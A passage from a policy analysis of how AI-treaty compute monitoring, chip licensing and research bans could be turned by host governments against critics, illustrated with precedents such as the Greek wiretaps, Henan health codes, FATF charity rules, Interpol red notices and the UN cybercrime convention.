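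Under equal quotas, inspections need not weigh more heavily on open societies, at least when measured by the number of visits. State B would receive more visits per site. Whether the inspections would harm State A more depends on how many of its 50 visits went to its leading laboratories.

A treaty with many members would more likely copy the IAEA. Its members would want a neutral inspectorate and a rule against discrimination, and the safest way to avoid accusations of bias is to allocate inspections by declared quantities. Most visits would then go to the United States and any other country with many large data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate of this kind for AI, modelled partly on the chemical weapons body. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections, so no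 government would have to make an accusation.

Automatic triggers would remove some of the politics but would probably not change who was inspected. Suppose harmless events, such as a faulty meter, set off one false alarm a year for every 100,000 monitored chips. State A would have 100 false alarms a year and State B would have 19, the same 84 to 16 split as under the rule based on declared chips. A hidden cluster would add to State B's total only if the sensors covered it.

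## How a host government could turn treaty monitoring on its own population

Automatic triggers would depend on sensors that record all year round, whereas an inspector visits a data centre for only a few days. Somebody in the host country has to install the sensors, power them and connect them to a network, which gives the host government chances to use the records itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes ways to check limits on AI research, concedes that others could misuse the mechanisms it describes.

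How much harm a host government could do depends on what the monitoring records contain. A count of chips would hardly help it find its critics, but a record of the questions people type into a chatbot would help a great deal.

### What each level of monitoring records about people

| What the monitors record | What inspectors learn | What a government could learn about individuals |
|---|---|---|
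| Chip location | Whether declared chips have moved | Who owns or hosts the chips |
| Power and network use | When a cluster is busy, and roughly how | When a small team is working |
| Workload type | Whether the chips are training a model | What somebody is researching |
| Cloud customers' identities | Who bought enough computing for a large run | Names, contact details and stated projects |
| Prompts and outputs | Whether people use a model for forbidden work | Illnesses, debts, beliefs and political plans |

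Of the data that monitoring could collect, a chip's location is the least revealing. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of Senator Cotton's bill, that timing a chip's replies would locate it only to within about 50 miles, an area that can hold a whole city. It also says that companies would keep the data and would alert the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That protects customers less in a country such as China, where the law obliges companies to help the intelligence agencies.

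The ownership register that would accompany location checks would contain more information about people than the checks themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central database of each advanced chip's serial number, past owners, declared use and every transfer. A large company would be listed as a company, but a researcher who bought a few chips for herself would be listed by name.

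Power readings from a site with hundreds of staff reveal nothing about any one person, but if three people rent a small cluster, the readings show when they work, and a burst of activity before an election might interest the police. CAIS Action Fund mentions that power patterns could reveal training schedules, though its point is that chip operators already collect such data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could show what chips are doing if a state was trying to fool the monitors. They think the readings might be enough if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, so the limits of power readings create a reason to ask for more intrusive monitoring.

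Network monitoring deals more directly with what people write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would tap a cluster's traffic and process it for later checks. If the cluster runs a chatbot, much of that traffic is users' messages. An official could not read the messages if the device stored only fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the data. But if each message had its own code and the method for computing it was public, an official who already had a banned leaflet could compute its code and look for a match.

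A report of workload type can be a single label, "training" or "not training", or it can include much more detail. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips could eventually report how much computing a project used, which data it used and which training techniques. They warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

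The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the illustrative threshold. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to show a treaty body all its code and training data. Because the data might include health or banking records, officials would see it under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. Treaty staff could therefore see the records of hospital patients who have never rented a chip.

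Customer identity checks would copy banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues want large cloud providers to verify customers' identities, record their intended uses, link usage logs to named users and compare the names with international watchlists. They note that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. A cloud company that feared such a fine would have a reason to report any customer who looked suspicious, since an unnecessary report would do it little harm.

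Prompts and outputs are the data a government could most easily turn on its own population. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a neighbour, so a government could use logs of the conversations to identify its critics without informers. A treaty that covers only training runs would not need these logs, but one that also restricts what people do with finished models might. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies already monitor use, for example to catch customers who want help with biological weapons. An official could ask such a company to look for critics of the government as well.

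*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension, and lists abuse by authoritarian governments among the risks of centralised control over computing. Cryptography can ease the trade-off, but someone still has to decide what information leaves the data centre.

### From a few training sites to everybody's computer

The number of people under observation grows very quickly as rules extend beyond the largest sites. The figures below are invented for State B and assume that the monitoring wrongly flags one person in 10,000 each year.

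| What the rules cover | People in the records | People wrongly flagged each year |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 50 declared sites | 5,000 | Fewer than one |
| Cloud customers as well | 200,000 | 20 |
| Use of running models as well | 300 million | 30,000 |
| Home computers as well | 400 million | 40,000 |

If ten people in State B were using models for forbidden work, officials checking all use would have to investigate about 30,000 innocent people, or 3,000 for each guilty one. A police officer who wanted to open a file on a particular journalist could easily hide her among them.

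The reference case, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, belongs in the first row, but technical progress would move it down the table. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what developers could build, a treaty would have to cut its minimum cluster size by two-thirds each year. Their draft treaty covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After three years at that rate, the limit would be about 0.6 of an H100. If a good gaming computer has a tenth of an H100's computing power, an assumption made here, it would come under the rules in less than five years.

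Scher and colleagues say that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would not be morally desirable. They propose slowing progress by banning some AI research, but this moves the monitoring from machines to people. Governments would track the employment of researchers who had worked on restricted topics, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

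Those groups are much smaller than the population of chatbot users, but each person in them would attract more attention. The draft allows a researcher's home government to oversee her interview, to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. A Chinese engineer who is one of the few people able to tell foreign inspectors about a covert run would then have to answer their questions in front of an official from Beijing.

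Distrust could extend monitoring even if algorithms stopped improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states that distrusted chip monitoring might demand to see every workload. As a last resort, they might switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The United States and China would begin with very little trust, and each discovery of a hidden cluster would strengthen the case for monitoring more computers.

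### Who gets a copy

Data from a treaty's sensors would probably pass through the host government before reaching foreign inspectors. Under the draft treaty, each government would compile a register of its clusters, update it every 90 days and make a domestic agency responsible for keeping in touch with researchers. If a ministry collected usage logs for 10,000 cloud customers and told the inspectorate only that none of them had crossed the threshold, the ministry would still have the logs. The treaty's confidentiality rules would bind the inspectorate's staff but might not bind the ministry.

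A Greek wiretapping case shows how hard it is to control who uses a monitoring system once it exists. Modern telephone exchanges can copy calls for the police. Intruders planted hidden software in Vodafone's exchanges in Greece and used this function to tap the phones of more than 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. The tapping continued for months around and after the 2004 Athens Olympics, and the calls went to prepaid mobile phones. Vodafone learned of it in early 2005, after a fault in the intruders' software interfered with text messages. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has convicted anyone.

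The second case comes from the United States, where the law requires telephone companies to make their networks ready for court-authorised wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cyber security agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies, stolen customers' call records and copied some of the information that American agencies had requested under court orders. Beijing could use such information to learn which of its agents were under suspicion. China denied involvement.

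Both cases show that outsiders can gain access to a function built for a narrow and lawful purpose, even in democracies with courts to supervise it. Neither is host capture, since the Greek government was a victim and the American one lost control of its own data. A host government could get in more easily than the hackers did because it could order the operator to give it access. A treaty register of State A's cloud customers would also be valuable to State B's intelligence services, which could use it to find exiles and their supporters.

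The draft treaty would give Beijing some of that information without hacking. Its technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each training run above 10^22 operations anywhere in the world. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, by the draft's estimate. If Tibetan exiles in Germany wanted to train a translation model above that threshold, a Chinese official could refuse permission, and Beijing would receive information about the project.

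The draft also protects whistleblowers' identities, allowing disclosure only when strictly necessary. It doesn't reconcile this with the duty to withhold nothing from Washington and Beijing. An engineer in Shenzhen thinking of reporting her employer would have to guess which clause the technical body would follow.

### New purposes for old data

Officials can also collect data for a legitimate purpose and then use it for another. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra calls this "function creep" and gives the example of facial recognition, which police forces may adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance.

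The clearest recent case is from Henan province in China. During the Covid pandemic, Chinese cities gave each resident a coloured phone code, and a red code barred its holder from public transport and most buildings. In the spring of 2022, several small rural banks in Henan froze their customers' accounts. That June, many depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, or who only planned to, found that their codes had turned red although they had no link to an infection. The city's own investigation found that officials had wrongly assigned red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city disciplined five officials.

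The Henan officials used an existing database that linked names to permission to travel, so they needed no new equipment or law. The abuse came from a city government, so a promise from the national leadership would not have prevented it. Depositors discovered it because many of them had the same problem at once and compared notes online, and public anger then forced the authorities to act. A customer who lost access to computing because of a secret treaty alert might never find anyone else in the same position. An international obligation could also give officials a respectable legal excuse for cutting people off.

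A national register of cloud customers would invite similar uses. The tax office might ask for access, then the police, and each request could sound reasonable by itself. In an open society, a newspaper could report the police request and a customer could challenge it in court. Even there, a new use of an existing database is harder to resist than a proposal to build one.

Data can also outlast the treaty that justified collecting them. The draft treaty would let a party withdraw after 12 months' notice. The departing government would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, but the withdrawal article does not require it to delete its registers or return monitoring equipment. Inspectors lose interest in a log once they know that nobody broke the limit that year, but the name of somebody who trained a model on banned history books could be useful to a security service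 for decades.

Nuclear monitoring has gone on for over half a century without becoming a well-known tool of domestic repression. The IAEA says it has more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world. But the cameras mostly film uranium, plutonium and machines, and the few people in view already work under close supervision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes similar tamper-evident cameras for data centres, which on their own would reveal little more than who works there. The nuclear record is therefore reassuring about cameras, but it is little guide to the risks of collecting customer lists or prompts.

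### When the monitors go silent

A host government can also abuse a monitoring system by switching it off. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials suspected a test of a nuclear-powered missile. Russia hosts some of the stations that look for signs of secret nuclear tests for an international organisation in Vienna. Within two days, the two nearest stations that measure radioactive particles had stopped sending data, and two more stopped on 13 August.

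The Russian operators reported communication problems. A senior Russian diplomat said that sending the data was voluntary, a fair legal point because the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never come into force. To take an invented figure, if each of the four stations independently failed in 2 per cent of weeks, all four would fail in the same week about once in six million weeks. A fault in a shared network would make simultaneous failures much more likely, but the timing was still suspicious. Other stations in the network registered the explosion, but outsiders lost measurements from the four silent stations that could have helped explain what had exploded.

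An AI treaty would probably have fewer independent sources of evidence than a nuclear treaty, because radioactive particles drift across borders and a training run releases nothing into the air. If State B cut the connection to one data centre for five months, inspectors would know that something had happened there but might be unable to reconstruct what the chips had done.

In February 2021 Iran ended some of the access it had granted inspectors under the 2015 nuclear deal. It let the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras keep recording, but it held the recordings and said it would release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. It never released them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras, and the agency said it had lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made.

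In an AI treaty, this arrangement would help a host government both hide violations and watch its own population. Iran's recordings showed workshops and equipment, but the logs of a monitored cloud provider would hold detailed records of its customers. If State B kept those logs and refused to share them, foreign inspectors would lose their evidence of violations, while State B's police would still have the customer records. The government could also disconnect the monitors at its own covert site and leave them running everywhere else.

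### The power to stop a chip

Some proposals would let an authority stop a chip as well as monitor it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes offline licensing, in which each licence covers a certain amount of work and the chip then slows down or stops until it gets a new one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority refuse a licence if a chip moved to a prohibited place or had a link to a "disallowed actor". They leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the licences. If a national regulator issued them, the host government could decide who was disallowed.

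A newspaper might rent 50 chips to search its archive and translate its articles, under licences that last 30 days. A government that wanted to silence it could already send the police or order the cloud company to cancel the contract, but people would notice. With licensing, the regulator could instead withhold the renewal, call it a routine delay and cite the confidentiality of treaty business. The chips would stop within a month. Vipra warns that governments could use such controls to shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with the state's favourites.

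The power could extend well beyond the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that authorities might restrict violators' access to software updates, cloud services and even electricity or the internet. Such restrictions might be proportionate for a company that hid a cluster of 20,000 chips, but they would be a very broad power to give an official who faced no independent court.

Requiring several governments to approve a licence makes cheating harder but shutdowns easier. Scher and colleagues mention such a scheme as one way to discourage states from leaving the treaty. If every chip needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, neither government could license a covert run alone. But either could stop any data centre by refusing, including one that belonged to a political opponent at home. If one approval were enough, neither could shut a data centre down alone, but each could license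 its own covert run.

CNAS thinks good engineering can avoid most of these dangers. It contrasts the secure component in Apple's iPhones, which protects the customer, with the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that let officials read encrypted communications. The US government abandoned the Clipper chip after security experts and privacy campaigners attacked it. That outcome depended on critics who could examine the proposal and oppose it in public. Chinese engineers might find a similar flaw in a Huawei chip, but they could not campaign against it in the same way. Beijing complained that a foreign government might control Nvidia's H20, whereas a Chinese customer of a domestic chip would have to worry about his own government.

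### Would a surveillance state gain anything new?

A common reply is that a government like China's would learn little from treaty monitoring because it already watches its citizens closely. Chinese law requires many online services to check users' real identities, and Beijing can demand records from any cloud company in the country. On this view, a host government's use of monitoring against its own population matters most where the state is weaker.

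Invented numbers can illustrate the reply. Suppose a government can already identify an online critic with probability *e*, and treaty monitoring would independently identify the same person with probability *m*. Monitoring then raises the chance of identification by *m*(1 − *e*), or 0.6(1 − *e*) if *m* is 0.6. Multiplying that increase by the chance that no court or public outcry stops the government from using what it finds gives the added risk to the critic.

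| | Closed state | Partly free state | Open state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chance of identifying a critic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Extra chance from treaty monitoring | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Chance that nothing prevents its use | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Extra risk to each critic | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

By this measure, critics in the partly free state face the largest increase, because their government has a lot left to learn about them and its courts might not stop it. More people could still be affected in the closed state. If the closed state had a million critics and the partly free state had 100,000, monitoring would expose another 60,000 people in the closed state and 21,000 in the partly free one.

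Even where surveillance is heavy overall, it has gaps. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home leaves no conversation logs with a provider. A treaty that covered home computers could close one of the few private spaces left in such a country, and the people who use that space probably have the most to fear.

Beijing might value treaty monitoring more for controlling companies and local officials than for watching individuals. Didi once answered a regulator's demand for data with paper printouts, and provincial officials disabled pollution monitors. Tamper-resistant meters in every large data centre would make such evasion much harder. They would also make China's declaration more accurate, as other parties want, but the treaty cannot easily achieve this without giving the leadership more power over private firms, which some of those parties might not want.

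Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism differently. They accept that governments could abuse the monitoring in their draft, but they think an unrestrained race is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent system. If that is right, some extra surveillance could be justified. But the argument only applies to a treaty that prevents such a system. The reference case only requires the two countries to declare large runs, so the argument could not justify intrusive monitoring there.

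They also point out that the American government already spies extensively, including on Americans, and inspects nuclear plants. Those examples show that a democracy can tolerate such powers, though Americans have often fought over the spying in court and in Congress. The examples are less reassuring about a country where nobody could challenge the government in court.

In many partly free states, little of this would matter at first because they have few large data centres to monitor and their citizens mostly use models that run abroad, where the logs would be kept. That would change if the treaty covered small clusters and home computers. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that countries with weak regulators would need foreign money or technical help to build their verification systems. A government that could not afford a national register of computers and their owners might then receive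 one as development aid.

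## How governments have used international security obligations against opponents

A government can also use a treaty against its opponents without touching any monitoring equipment, by passing a broad law that the treaty seems to require and using it on people the negotiators never had in mind. The best evidence comes from counter-terrorism. An international body orders every state to create an offence but lets each one define it, and some governments define it broadly enough to cover protest or charity work. Foreign reviewers then check whether the law exists and whether prosecutors use it, but pay less attention to whom they prosecute. When human rights groups object, the government replies that it is only meeting its obligations.

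### A crime without a definition

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money, deny them safe haven and make terrorist acts serious crimes in domestic law, but it did not define a terrorist act. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. It set up a committee to monitor the results and called on all states to report within 90 days.

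The resolution mentions human rights once, in a clause asking states to ensure that asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism. The next clause asks them not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing extradition. Both were requests, to be carried out in line with international law, but the second weakened a traditional defence against extradition for dissidents whose own governments called them terrorists.

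The Council had a practical reason not to define terrorism. Governments had argued for decades over whether armed liberation movements were terrorists, and could not have settled the question in 17 days. UNODC (2019), the UN's crime office, cites the legal scholar Ben Saul's view that the omission led to "decentralized and haphazard national implementation". UNODC adds that the Council first mentioned states' duty to uphold human rights while fighting terrorism in 2003. In 2004 the Council described the violence it had in mind, but did not order states to narrow the laws they had already passed. By 2012 Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries with new or revised counter-terrorism laws.

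The Security Council has since written protections into binding rules. Two resolutions, from 2022 and 2024, exempt humanitarian work from all UN sanctions, including those aimed at terrorists, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council. The first came 21 years after resolution 1373, and neither defines terrorism for the purposes of criminal law.

### What the reviewers rewarded

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about 40 members, sets the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its reviewers grade each country's laws and how well they work. It may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", which can make foreign banks wary of them. Under its Recommendation 8, governments should stop terrorists from using non-profit organisations to raise or move money.

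FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) acknowledged that some countries had justified restrictions on non-profits in the name of "FATF compliance", in some cases intentionally. The restrictions included intrusive supervision, blocked bank accounts and forced closure. RUSI, a London defence think tank, reports in *FATF's Recommendation 8* that some states gave charities the same duties to report financial crime as banks, although assessments had found that terrorists rarely abused charities.

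FATF's reviews did little to discourage this. Most assessed whether a country had based its measures on risk, but not whether the measures were proportionate. They largely left out possible abuses, even ones that credible sources had widely reported. Suppose one country freezes the accounts of ten charities, eight of which finance terrorists, and another freezes 1,000 to catch the same eight. A reviewer who looked only for laws and enforcement would find the second country at least as diligent, although 992 of its targets were innocent.

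The demand for enforcement hasn't eased. FATF reported in 2025 that nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. A government with a poor grade can raise it by bringing more cases, some of which will be sound, but it has had much less to gain from leaving harmless charities alone.

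FATF has tried to correct the problem by revising Recommendation 8, in 2016 to make clear that only some non-profits needed supervision, and again in 2023. FATF (2023) said that only a small portion of the organisations covered might face a high risk, and that governments need not make charities check their customers as banks do. The Charity & Security Network (2024), an American group, welcomed the draft but predicted that better wording alone would not end the abuse.

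In June 2025, FATF agreed on procedures for dealing with misapplied rules (FATF, 2025). The U.S. Treasury said the procedures target governments that disrupt non-profit work "under the guise of" fighting money laundering. A complaint needs the support of two official parties, one of them a FATF member. Charities cannot start one, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism*.

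Charities can send evidence to reviewers before an assessment, but doing so may be dangerous. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's equivalent body, shares whatever it receives with the country under review and identifies the source, according to its paper *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*. A charity that reports a crackdown is therefore identified to the government responsible for it. MONEYVAL also has no procedure for telling the charity whether reviewers used its evidence.

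### Nicaragua and India

Mass protests broke out in Nicaragua in April 2018, and the security forces killed many demonstrators. That July, parliament passed a law on money laundering and terrorist financing, which the government presented as a way to meet international standards. The UN human rights office objected that the law was worded so vaguely that it could be used against people who were only protesting. Courts later convicted protest leaders of terrorism.

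FATF put Nicaragua on its grey list in February 2020. In 2022 the government passed a stricter law on non-profits and closed thousands of them. FATF took the country off the list that October because it had fixed the weaknesses in its financial rules. In the same announcement, FATF expressed strong concern that Nicaragua might be misapplying those rules to suppress non-profits. The delisting affected Nicaragua's banks, but the expression of concern did not. In August 2024 the government closed another 1,500 organisations in one day.

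India has independent courts and competitive elections, but its government has also used such laws against critics. India joined FATF in 2010. In 2012 it widened its main counter-terrorism law, the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, citing the commitments it had made on joining. The Act makes bail very hard to get, so prosecutors can keep a suspect in prison for years without a conviction. Stan Swamy, an 84-year-old Jesuit priest who had campaigned for the rights of indigenous people, died in custody in 2021 while awaiting trial under the Act.

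Indian organisations also need registration or permission to receive foreign money, and the government has cancelled more than 20,000 registrations. In September 2020 Amnesty International stopped its work in India after the authorities froze its bank accounts. Officials accused it of bringing in foreign money illegally, while Amnesty called the freeze a reprisal for its reports. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld tighter rules on foreign donations. In its 2024 review, FATF gave India a low mark on non-profits and asked it to target its measures according to risk. But FATF also pressed India to complete more prosecutions for terrorist financing.

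An open society therefore offers some protection against this kind of abuse but does not always prevent it. Indian newspapers reported Swamy's case at length, and his lawyers argued for bail in court, but he still died in custody.

### Arrest at another government's request

Interpol passes requests between the police forces of almost 200 countries. At a member's request, it can issue a red notice, which asks police elsewhere to find a suspect and hold them pending extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political, military, religious or racial matters. But a government can accuse a critic of fraud or vandalism, and Interpol's staff cannot re-examine every case.

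The footballer Hakeem al-Araibi fled Bahrain, and Australia recognised him as a refugee. A Bahraini court had convicted him in his absence over an attack on a police station, although he said he had been playing in a televised match at the time. In November 2018 Interpol issued a red notice for him at Bahrain's request, despite its policy against issuing notices for refugees at the request of the country they fled. Australian police told Thai police that he was flying to Bangkok, and Thailand arrested him when he landed. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

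The Thai and Australian police followed a routine in which they acted on Bahrain's accusation before anyone had tested it, and they did not need to share Bahrain's aims to do so. Democracies can therefore help persecute an exile when an international system passes them the request.

### The cybercrime treaty

The newest obligation of this kind is the convention against cybercrime, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 after Russia had pressed for one. According to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 96 countries had signed it by early December 2026, including Britain, Canada and Australia, but not the United States. Only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in its entry *United Nations Convention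 against Cybercrime*. China, Russia and Iran signed on the first day, and India signed in September 2026.

According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026), Moscow wanted the UN cybercrime convention to cover offences such as subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final list covers matters like hacking and fraud. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), includes a clause against interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights. Twenty-three states, including Russia and India, voted unsuccessfully to delete that clause.

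The convention's weak point is evidence sharing. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to UNODC notes, this includes offences beyond the convention's own list. A country that punishes insults to its president with up to three years in prison can therefore bring the offence within the treaty by raising the maximum to four. Meduza reports that a state may refuse a request on grounds of political persecution. This protects an exile only if the host government is willing to refuse, which it may not be if it is on good terms with the government he fled.

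States can also opt out of precise duties while keeping the flexible ones. When Qatar ratified the treaty, it declared that it was not bound by the articles on child abuse images, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and national values. It made no similar reservation about evidence of serious crimes.

Some governments already want to add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes their proposals, which a UN meeting was due to consider in January 2027. China has proposed a crime of deliberately using AI to spread false information, and liability for companies that should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, content about history and the criminal use of AI, and would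 keep a catch-all offence for other harmful acts committed through computers. Britain wants states to show first that no existing international agreement, including the convention, covers the conduct. If the Chinese proposal succeeded, a government could prosecute someone for AI-generated satire and describe the case as international co-operation.

### Would they have acted anyway?

Repressive governments had such laws long before these obligations existed. India restricted foreign donations in 1976, and in 1985 it passed a terrorism law that police used to arrest tens of thousands of people. Russia's "Yarovaya law" of 2016 made telecoms companies store the content of users' messages for six months. The cybercrime treaty requires only that states be able to intercept and preserve data for particular requests. Russia also started the campaign for the treaty, so the treaty can hardly explain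 Russia's laws.

The political scientists Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign funding for non-governmental organisations between 1993 and 2012. They used event history analysis, which estimates how conditions in each year change the chance that a country will act. In countries with competitive elections, more foreign aid was associated with a higher chance of a restrictive law, and they concluded that governments feared the money would help their opponents. This result supports the view that domestic politics motivates these laws, but it does not show whether international rules affect when a government acts or how easily it can defend itself.

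Other evidence suggests that international pressure does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on FATF's public list were more likely than others to criminalise terrorist financing as FATF wanted, partly because banks and investors reacted to the listing. But she measured compliance, and a country can comply without persecuting anybody. The cases FATF found in which officials restricted charities unintentionally, by misreading a rule, are better evidence that the rules themselves cause harm, since those officials presumably would not have restricted charities without the rule.

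An obligation can also make repression easier for governments that already want it. Suppose that 100 governments would like to close critical charities, that the benefits they expect are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that foreign criticism would do each of them 8 units of harm on the same scale. The 20 that expect benefits above 8 go ahead. If a treaty gives all 100 an excuse that reduces the harm to 7, 30 go ahead. All 30 will cite the treaty, though 20 of them would have acted without it. The treaty causes the other ten crackdowns and reduces the harm from criticism for the first 20 governments.

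Researchers would need comparisons to tell whether FATF follow-up led governments to pass restrictive laws or only gave them cover for laws they would have passed anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of countries passing a restrictive law each year rose from 5 to 12 per cent among those under follow-up, and from 5 to 8 per cent among the rest. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, follow-up caused four points of the seven-point rise. That assumption is doubtful, because countries under follow-up had weaker institutions to begin with. It would be safer to compare countries whose grades fell just above and just below the level that triggers a closer review.

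Even a clear result would not show whether FATF's pressure caused the suppression or served as an excuse for it. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society* (2025), much of the documented suppression happens during follow-up and grey-listing. Governments are then under the most pressure to legislate, but they also have their best excuse. Their behaviour afterwards is better evidence. A government that had misunderstood Recommendation 8 should have loosened its law after FATF clarified the rule in 2023, while one that wanted an excuse would keep the law and find another reason for it. Nicaragua went on closing organisations after it left the grey list and after FATF objected in public, so FATF's demands were probably a pretext there. Drafts written before the obligation existed, or clauses that go well beyond it, would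 also suggest a pretext.

### AI duties with the same weakness

The reporting duty in the reference case would be hard to use against opponents, because a prosecutor could not plausibly accuse a journalist of having carried out such a large training run. Related offences would be more dangerous. Resolution 1373 covered people who funded terrorism "directly or indirectly". If an AI law punished anyone who indirectly assisted an undeclared run, a prosecutor might charge a reporter who had kept leaked logs, or a lawyer who had advised the engineer who leaked them.

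More ambitious treaties would contain rules that are much easier to stretch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that governments might need to halt dangerous AI work, several of which have close precedents.

| Proposed duty | Closest precedent | What makes it open to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ban some lines of research | Terrorism offences without a definition | The government decides which ideas are dangerous |
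| Track and report researchers | Red notices | Other states may act before anyone tests the accusation |
| Licences to hold chips | Registration to receive foreign money | Officials can refuse without proving an offence |
| Monitor researchers' computers | Sharing evidence of "serious crimes" | The government decides what justifies a search |

The research ban has the vaguest terms. Barnett and colleagues suggest that authorities could prohibit particular kinds of algorithmic research "deemed too dangerous or destabilizing". A government might apply that label to research on running capable models on home computers. Treaty negotiators might agree in good faith, since such methods would let people avoid monitored data centres. The same methods would also let citizens use AI without their government seeing what they asked. A prosecutor who wanted to punish a researcher for giving citizens that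 privacy could cite the risk to monitoring instead, and foreign experts could not easily call the charge absurd.

A precise list of banned techniques would leave governments less room to use the ban against opponents, but it would soon be out of date as researchers invented new techniques. A general clause covering similar work would solve that problem but restore the government's discretion. Officials could also argue for keeping the list secret, because publishing it might tell a covert programme which techniques were worth pursuing, but researchers might then not learn that their work was illegal until the police arrived.

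Governments could abuse a duty to report researchers in the same way they have abused Interpol's notices. Barnett and colleagues propose tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, so that none of them joins a secret project. If a Chinese engineer emigrated and criticised the government, Beijing could report her as a suspected member of a covert programme. Other parties would have to investigate, because some reports of this kind would be true, and she might lose her visa or her job before they cleared her.

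Barnett and colleagues rate tracking researchers and tracking chip shipments as technically ready now. They give their lowest rating to location checks built into chips and to monitoring consumer computers. A government in a hurry to show compliance might start by tracking researchers, because the equipment for checking chips is not ready.

Governments can also abuse licences, though less visibly. *A Narrow Path*, a plan summarised by Barnett and colleagues, would require licences based on compute thresholds. If the threshold fell far enough to cover universities and newspapers, an official could refuse one a licence by calling it unsuitable. Under India's registration system, an organisation can similarly lose its foreign income without a criminal trial. Clear criteria and a right of appeal to an independent court would help, but in a closed state the judges would answer to the same leadership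 as the official.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse requests that would violate international agreements, a measure with no close precedent. A government that controlled those companies could tell them what an agreement forbade. The model would then refuse to answer a question about, say, a banned research method, and no official would have to open a case. The user would have no decision to challenge and might not know that a government had asked for the refusal.

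Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. They argue that acting early on chips could prevent more intrusive rules later, once dangerous models had spread. They may be right about the chips, but their argument supports starting with hardware and not tracking researchers until that becomes necessary.

How reviewers judge compliance would matter too. Inspectors can check a limit on training runs by examining chips and logs, without counting convictions, but a ban on a line of research leaves no such physical trace. Reviewers would probably judge a country by whether it had passed a law and whether prosecutors had used it. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF wants reviewers of financial rules to count disproportionate restrictions on charities as a failure to comply. An AI treaty could treat the prosecution of legitimate researchers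 the same way, but reviewers would have to see the evidence in each case, and a government could classify it as a state secret.

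## Treaty designs meant to even the burden

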